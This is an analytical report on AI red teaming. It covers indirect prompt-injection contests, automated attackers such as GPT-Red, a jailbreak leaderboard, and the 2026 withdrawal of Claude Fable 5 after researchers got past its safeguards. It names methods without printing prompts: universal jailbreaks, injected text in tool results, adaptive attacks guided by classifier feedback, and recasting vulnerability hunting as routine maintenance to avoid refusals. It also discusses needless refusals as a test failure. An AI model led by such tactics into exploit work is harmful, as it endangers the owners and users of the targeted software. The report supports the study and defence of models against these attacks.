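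Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. This is plausible, and the Khmer case fits it, but their paper describes how the exercises worked without giving success rates or comparing the public with an expert team. The pilot is better evidence that a government body can recruit a team from the public than that such a team finds more weaknesses.

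### Prizes steer the search

The prize rules of the 2025 agent challenge had a large influence on what people looked for. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the $171,800 as follows:

| Rewarded achievement | Prize money |
|---|---|
| Ranking high by number of successes | $86,000 |
| Each success, from a shared pool | $45,000 |
| Being first to beat a model in all of a round's scenarios | $25,800 |
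| Reporting harmless requests that agents refused | $10,000 |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 |

A common fault in safety tests is that a model can earn a perfect score by refusing everything. The reward for reporting needless refusals corrects this.

Entrants got ranking credit only once for each model in each scenario. This removed the incentive to repeat a trick for money, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers had done in 2022, but it also meant that a second way of beating the same model in the same scenario earned no more credit. The most profitable discovery was a template that worked nearly everywhere, so the high transfer rates partly reflect what people were paid to find. A developer who wanted a list of all the ways to beat one model would need different rules.

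The scoring also had a ceiling. Gray Swan reports that the five leading entrants tied on 924 successes each, so speed decided their order. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably beaten 21 of the models in all 44 scenarios. If so, a better attacker could not have scored higher against those models.

### A few people produce most of the successes

In the indirect injection contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these groups each came from one person. The largest contained 63 attacks, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Several models might have looked safer if that one person had not taken part.

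This makes the results less precise than one would expect from the number of chats. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that used software tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is valid only if the chats were independent, but most came from a few dozen people who reused their own ideas. A different group of 464 entrants could easily produce a rate well outside it.

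The organisers would have struggled to invite only those 50 people, because it is hard to know in advance whom to invite. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Few companies would have looked for a red teamer there. After the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan and AISI offered fast-tracked job interviews to the top ten. Much of the value of open entry may lie in finding such people, who can then work on more demanding private tests.

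### Artificial scenarios

The indirect injection contest gave attackers unusual advantages. They could read the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew which action it had to take, whereas a real criminal would have to guess much of this. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra filters, and most of the models had to answer without first reasoning step by step. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected text.

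The attackers had more information than usual, but the success rates also depended on their skill, and a better attacker could exceed them. Entrants also could not follow up an attack that had partly worked, as a patient criminal might. The figures are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often real agents will go wrong.

There is some evidence that realism affects how often attacks succeed. The success rate was lowest, at 2.51%, in the coding scenarios, which the organisers based on records of actual work by coding agents. It was nearly twice as high in the tool scenarios, where an AI model simulated some of the tools' replies. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the examples models see in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios may exaggerate the danger, though the kinds of task also differed.

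### Attacks go out of date

Zou criticises ordinary benchmarks for giving a false sense of security, because their targets are fixed in advance and their attacks do not adapt to the model. In the Arena, attacks do adapt while a contest is running. But once the organisers store the successful attacks as a benchmark, both criticisms apply to that benchmark too.

Gray Swan also gives the companies that sponsor its contests data for improving their models. This is a good use of the data, but it makes later scores on the same attacks harder to interpret. The stored attacks from the indirect injection contest worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may be more resistant in general, or it may just be better at resisting the kinds of attack people were using in 2025. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026)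 reports a larger drop for the type of attack that had ranked first in the contest, from over 95% success on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The organisers have tried to slow this ageing by keeping most attacks private and planning new contests every quarter. They published only 95 attacks from the indirect injection contest, all of which had beaten Qwen and none of which worked on any company's closed model. By December 2026 Gray Swan had held 19 contests and was using the attacks from them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models on the tracker differed widely in how they behave as agents, and that models anyone can download fared worst. Keeping the test items secret stops developers from training on them,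 but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test, and repeatability is one of the main reasons for testing systematically.

### The 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, again on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI funded $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Kahn reports that the public can attack only models with their safeguards in place. In separate private contests, vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes test models without safeguards. The rules require a person to direct each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

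Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In the first contest, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Setting up an attack on an agent takes considerably more technical skill, and the models have become much harder to beat. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep members interested.

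Gray Swan has added permanent challenges for beginners and certificates they can show employers. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Even so, the work is now harder to get into than experimenting with chatbot prompts was in 2023.

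## 2025 and 2026: automated attackers compared with people

As the best-protected models became harder to break and fewer people could break them, developers had more reason to automate the testing. Automated red teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to generate and refine attacks. A program can make hundreds of thousands of attempts and record every one, which suits systematic testing. It is harder to establish whether a program finds what a skilled person would find, because most comparisons give people and programs different information, budgets or definitions of success.

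### How an automated attacker works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the attack process as a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the prompts that came closest to working, and updates its approach before proposing more. A person who refines a jailbreak by trial and error does much the same. An automated attacker may rewrite the best prompts, or it may train the attacking model to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

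In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker a fixed number of queries to a model. The attacker solved more of the test problems when it could read each result before writing the next attack than when it made the same number of independent tries. The advantage was clearest with many queries.

An attacker that earns points only for success has every reason to find one trick and repeat it, as some of Anthropic's paid crowdworkers did in 2022. Designers can prevent this by rewarding variety as well. In a simple version,

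score = success − λ × similarity to earlier attacks,

where success and similarity run from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much variety matters. If λ is 0.5, an exact copy of an old success scores 0.5, and a success by a completely new method scores 1.

Wallace and colleagues trace automated red teaming of language models to a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had one language model write test questions for another. Early systems either followed a prompt or trained on a few narrow goals. Other researchers adapted mathematical methods that had easily fooled image-recognition software, but these were slow and took a lot of computation on text. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method from 2023 takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Two of its inventors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, later founded Gray Swan.

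Such methods found things that people missed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human red teamers often overlook unnatural-looking inputs that work very well. It also cites evidence that the best AI attackers had matched experienced people. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system of two AI agents, one that runs tests and one that proposes new kinds of attack. Its designers report that its test sets were as diverse as those made by people, but warn that its proposals may be biased towards certain strategies.

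In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks adapted to each defence got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They also reported a comparison in which stored attacks all failed, while human contestants from a field of over 500 succeeded in every scenario.

### Claims that software has overtaken people

By summer 2026, two companies were claiming that software was better than people at attacking models. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a podcast interview from that June, Kolter said that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, was now "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models and had beaten them in a recent competition. Fredrikson added that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed amount of time on a specific set of tasks, but he did not think it had reached superhuman red teaming. People might therefore still find more if they had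 a month or could choose what to look for.

Neither founder gave figures. Both have a commercial interest in the claim because Gray Swan sells automated red teaming to AI developers. Kolter is also on OpenAI's board.

Kolter also said that training a good automated attacker takes a lot of data from people. General-purpose models do this job poorly because their safety training makes them refuse it, and making a model bigger does not necessarily help. Gray Swan's public contests are one source of human attacks. If Shade learned from people like those it later beat, a company that stopped recruiting people because Shade was better might also lose its source of new ideas.

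OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, depends less on human examples. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, at the same time as a varied group of defending models. In each round, GPT-Red receives a scenario, a goal and one place to put its text, such as a search result that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. GPT-Red earns nothing for attacks that alter something a real attacker could not control. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Training against many defenders also discourages it from relying on one model's quirks.

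Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the 2025 indirect prompt injection contest. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human entrants when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human entrants. This is stronger evidence than Kolter's remark, but it concerns one kind of attack, in which the goal and the place to insert the text were already chosen. Training GPT-Red also used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type, which few testers could afford.

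OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. That probably made the model safer, but it also made GPT-Red a less independent test of it. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that models can learn to resist the attack patterns in their training data while remaining vulnerable to others.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, set out to compare rival companies, which a developer cannot do by testing its own attacker on its own models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, complained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that enormous effort went into measuring what models can do and essentially none into measuring whether their safeguards hold.

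For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They avoided copying published prompts word for word, because developers tend to block those. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own. The others disguise the request, change what surrounds it, or follow up on the model's first answer. Even with limits on how they can be combined, the techniques allow more than 100 million different attacks.

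The team ran 1,500 of these attacks on each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer specified the other 500, favouring techniques that had worked in the past but not tailoring them to any model. Software ran both sets without changing any attack in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they considered powerful but too expensive to run on this scale.

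Each attack could be used with any of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it obtained substantial, relevant help with at least 75% of the requests in any one field. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to a second round of 24 requests, and those that passed were tested on all 72.

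Three AI graders had to pass an answer before it counted. People checked 600 of the answers, and after a second look at the disagreements, the team found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. The missed successes make the 75% threshold harder to reach. If the graders missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold. Many attacks did pass, so the graders probably missed a smaller share of successes when an attack worked well, but the counts are still more likely to be too low than too high.

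| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 guided attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

### What the expert added

The totals for Grok and Gemini understate the benefit of guidance, because the expert's set was half the size of the random one. On Gemini, random search took about 56 attacks per universal jailbreak, while guided search took about two. On Grok, random search took 16 and guided search took 1.3.

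In another way, the totals exaggerate the benefit. Timm and colleagues counted an attack only once even if it worked in several fields, but they counted near-duplicates separately. The expert reused a small set of reliable techniques throughout the 500 attacks, so many of the 385 that worked on Grok must have had a lot in common, and they represent far fewer than 385 separate weaknesses.

Guidance did not reveal a new kind of weakness either. Random and guided attacks tended to succeed and fail on the same models and in the same fields, and their results had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five fields. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. However, the design made this result likely, because the expert had to use the same 67 techniques, had to spread the attacks evenly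 over the same 23 starting points, and could not revise an attack after seeing it fail. The experiment measures how much one person's experience improves a program's choices, but it cannot show what that person would have found without these restrictions.

### What the prices mean

The average costs are what the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas spread through the pool. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost to an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests, and stops at the first success.

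Part of this estimate is a correction for near-duplicates. The overlap between two attacks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, leaving out any that all attacks have in common. If n equally good jailbreaks overlap by an average of r, the effective number of different ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Ten jailbreaks that overlap by half therefore count as about 1.8 (10/5.5), and the estimated cost of finding one rises by a factor of 5.5.

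On this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. The random search found none in biology for either model. The models' ranking stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, but the dollar amounts changed a good deal. For cyber requests on Grok, the simple average was $24 and the fuller estimate was $206, so the estimates are much more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The team also assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

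FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), was less careful than the full report. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every field tested. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology, even with expert guidance.

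Timm and colleagues could give only a minimum cost for a successful attack on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/n bound, 1,000 failures put the success rate below about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to need at least 333 attacks, which the team estimated would cost more than $14,200. The team gave the same figure for every model and field without a success, so it does not show which of them is safest.

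The minimum also applies only to someone searching this pool at random. If one attack in 10,000 worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the pool of 100 million would contain 10,000 universal jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of missing them all.

### GPT-5.6 Sol before and after its release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation released with the model on 9 July, gives direct evidence that universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol existed shortly before FAR.AI tested it. The UK's AISI tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix what AISI had found after each one. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as searching for vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July and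 found nothing.

The previous model, GPT-5.5, showed the same contrast. In its April 2026 documentation for the model, OpenAI reported that AISI took six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, about two months later, included no universal jailbreak. Both accounts of AISI's work come from OpenAI, though it had little reason to make its safeguards look weaker than they were.

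The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol differed in much more than whether people or a program did the searching, so it would be hasty to conclude that people had found what a program missed.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Several rounds before release | The week after release |
| View of the safeguards | Exact policy wording, the monitoring system's reasoning and live classifier verdicts | Ordinary paid access |
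| Attacks | Developed with live feedback | Fixed in advance |
| Tasks | Included long cyber tasks | Chat requests, some with scripted follow-ups |
| Fields | Universal jailbreaks reported in cyber | Five, including cyber |

FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported. The known weaknesses were therefore at least partly fixed, and AISI's own jailbreaks might also have failed that week. OpenAI does not claim to have solved the underlying problem, and reports that AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks. With GPT-5.5, a configuration error had prevented AISI from checking the final fixes.

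Being able to see how the safeguards responded was an even bigger advantage for AISI. An ordinary attacker whose prompt fails may see only a refusal. AISI could see the classifiers' labels and the monitoring system's reasoning for an attempt, so its experts could work out what to change. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but it makes "within hours" a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. OpenAI says real attackers would not have this feedback.

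The number of attempts explains little. In its first round alone, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of 40 requests, or 60,000 combinations per model, probably far more than a few experts could try by hand in several hours. But AISI's experts could build on an attack that almost worked, while FAR.AI's software had to move on to the next one on its list.

The experts may also have used software, so this is not strictly a comparison between people and machines. OpenAI does not specify AISI's methods. However, the institute's Xander Davies, who discusses its work on universal jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks*, is the first author of an automated adaptive attack that FAR.AI names among those it left out.

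Adaptive software also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, at least by OpenAI's looser definition. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to run software that looked for such jailbreaks. The best one barely reduced the model's ability, since with blocking switched off the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs the attacker completed none.

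AISI's experts kept succeeding even though OpenAI was searching on this scale. This is probably the best evidence in this case that skilled people add something, since both searches had privileged access to the same safeguards. However, the comparison was not controlled, because OpenAI gives no success rates for AISI's jailbreaks and does not say whether AISI attacked the system before or after the repairs prompted by OpenAI's own search.

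FAR.AI's clean result is good evidence that fixed combinations of well-known techniques rarely work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but very weak evidence that the model has no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's researchers seem to accept this, since one of them co-wrote AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which cites GPT-5.6 Sol as proof that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models.

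### One harmful answer at a time

Fable 5 also had a perfect result on FAR.AI's test, as did Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which the team tested two weeks earlier. Another automated study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), used an AI attacker to put 7,826 harmful requests to each model and obtained hundreds of harmful answers from both. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added Fable 5.1 and a stricter panel of five AI judges from different companies. The panel reviewed each apparent success, and at least four judges had to agree that the answer was harmful.

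| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches several lines of attack and drops the weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Revises a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not tested |
| Rewords the request persuasively, once | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Applies a fixed disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers did far better, usually needing only one or two revisions and no human expert. This supports the view that FAR.AI's test missed jailbreaks because its attacks were fixed, not just because they were automated.

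The studies appear to conflict mostly because they counted different things. Franco needed only one harmful answer to a request to count a success, and could design a new attack for each request. FAR.AI required a single attack to work on at least 54 of 72 requests in a field, and all of its requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks. Franco's requests also covered milder harms, such as copyright infringement and bad financial advice. A model can therefore give 620 harmful answers, as Fable 5 did, without having a universal jailbreak.

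The success rates in the top and bottom rows are also not directly comparable, because an entire search counts as one attempt in the top row, while each disguised prompt counts as one in the bottom row. Some of the gap between adaptive and fixed attacks therefore reflects extra tries. The judges also disagreed widely: four of them rated between 58% and 67% of the apparent successes harmful, and the fifth only 20%.

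Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the top row because it responded to fewer of the attacks, 56% against 91%. Among the attacks that got a response, the success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Refusing to respond is a good defence, but it may also inconvenience people with legitimate questions.

Fable 5.1 resisted attacks less well than the older Fable 5, especially when the attacker simply reworded a request persuasively. Franco had changed the attacking model between the two rounds, so a better attacker may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer should not assume that a new version is as resistant as the old one.

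### What a repeatable test guarantees

A fixed test works well for checking a new version of a model. When FAR.AI ran its attacks on two versions of Grok, the number of guided attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the numbers stayed about the same or rose. If different experts had searched freely each time, the change could have been due to their skill or luck.

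FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires a model's safeguards to prevent all known or easily found versions of these attacks from reliably obtaining help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that passing does not make a model secure. Failing is more informative, because it means that public techniques work on a model even though other companies already use defences that stop them.

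That is still valuable, because an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. The developer of the weakest model also cannot claim that the problem is unsolvable. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. General ability seems to matter little, as in Gray Swan's contests. *State of Jailbreaks* estimates that it accounts for about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks.

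Fixed tests go out of date, as Gray Swan's stored attacks did. FAR.AI does not publish the details of successful attacks and plans to revise its standard. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a later standardised test, also protects its attack details but makes provision for people who need to reproduce or audit the results. Even with these protections, someone still has to supply new attacks.

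Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak that red teamers find into a reusable template for future tests, much as Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests. But templates alone would not have reproduced AISI's method, which depended on reading the safeguards' reactions and trying again. A test would need an adaptive attacker to do that, and FAR.AI has put this off to a future version because of the cost. Franco's results suggest that one or two rounds of revision might be enough to expose many single failures, although a jailbreak that works across a whole field would presumably take much longer to find.

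## June and July 2026: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for all users worldwide. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of its safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. According to Anthropic, testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The withdrawal led to a public dispute about how much weight to give such test results.

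Fable 5 belongs to a family of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the first of these, Mythos Preview, to 12 American companies in April, including Amazon, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to members of this programme, called Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

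Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the cyber safeguards worked. A simple detector monitored the model's internal signals in every conversation and passed suspicious conversations to a safety classifier, which determined whether they were blocked. When one was blocked, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead on most interfaces. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes sessions about biology and chemistry.

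### What testers found before the release

Anthropic prepared a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or breaking into a system. Its older models could usually complete them, so when Fable 5 failed at one, the likely reason was its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to unlock most or all of the tasks.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
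|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on each of two methods | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
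| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic also acknowledged that entrants could not automate their attacks through a programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers might do. The bounty's evidence on Fable 5 itself consists of 2,000 failed submissions, which by the 3/n bound is consistent with a success rate of up to 15 in 10,000.

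Although Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back after a block, it completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent one of its five-day stretches on a method that AISI had developed in February for models whose internal workings attackers cannot see (CNAS, 2026). Trajectory Labs made some progress but found no universal jailbreak.

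The most worrying result came from AISI, whose red teamers found a jailbreak within hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using the time this took to measure the safeguards' strength, because it was also adapting its methods to long tasks during that time.

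Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that skilled people were making progress against it, and said so in the announcement. The company said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that monitoring would catch them before anyone used them widely.

### A disputed jailbreak

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker had used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

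Anthropic replied that some of these answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that anyone could find. It said the method got around the model's refusals but did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

That definition of a jailbreak is narrower than the usual one. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so talking a model out of a refusal is ordinarily considered a jailbreak even if nothing dangerous comes out. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but it was judging a claim against its own product, partly from usage records that outsiders could not inspect. Gray Swan's contests avoid such disputes by setting the scoring rules in advance.

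### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the same week, and Amazon reported their findings to Anthropic. Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She wrote in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

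The researchers had collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it outright to look for security problems, but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. Through several manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris saw nothing wrong in this, since defenders routinely find flaws, repair them and check the repairs. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn (2026) pointed out that an attacker could use the same process to learn where software is weak.

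Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the withdrawal, described the result as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, so its first account had slightly understated the finding.

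Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even its small, older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had the most to gain from that conclusion, but anyone with the report could check the results.

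However, the comparison relied on publicly known flaws, which may appear in a model's training data, and planted flaws, which are often simple. It therefore cannot show whether the same approach would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no weaker model could find, the ability its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon's researchers did not show that it would, and the weaker models' success does not rule it out.

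### The directive of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

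At about 1 p.m. on Friday, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. A formal letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

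The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from officials' remarks. In a post summarised in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it investigated.

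An administration official also told Axios that officials did not regard other companies' models as comparable threats, because none surpassed Mythos's level. On this view, what the first jailbreak produced matters less than what the model could do without its safeguards. Even a minor jailbreak of an exceptionally capable model is a reason to act before anyone knows how far it can be extended. Anthropic had encouraged this thinking by describing such models as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post in which a security researcher said that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

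The argument justifies a quick investigation better than the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. AISI's jailbreak, which sounds more serious than Amazon's in the published descriptions, had been in the system card since 9 June. If any weakness in the safeguards was intolerable, officials had grounds to act on the first day.

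Officials may have had other motives. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the winter over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Because these other concerns may have influenced the government, the severity of its response is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

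Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic, and nearly 150 signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, feared the decision would set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. That would seriously hurt efforts to find and fix weaknesses, because people report fewer of them when a report can shut down a product.

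The history of red teaming supports Anthropic's main objection to the standard the government had applied. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

### The return, and its cost in harmless requests

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government first eased its controls on 26 June, when it let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

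Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had treated the old safeguards as a national security problem and imposed the controls. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's own experts thought highly of those safeguards.

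The 99% figure applies to one technique, and many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI blocked in 2023 worked again after slight rewording. A classifier trained to detect a behaviour should generalise better than one that looks for particular wordings, but measuring how much better requires testing with attacks written after the repair.

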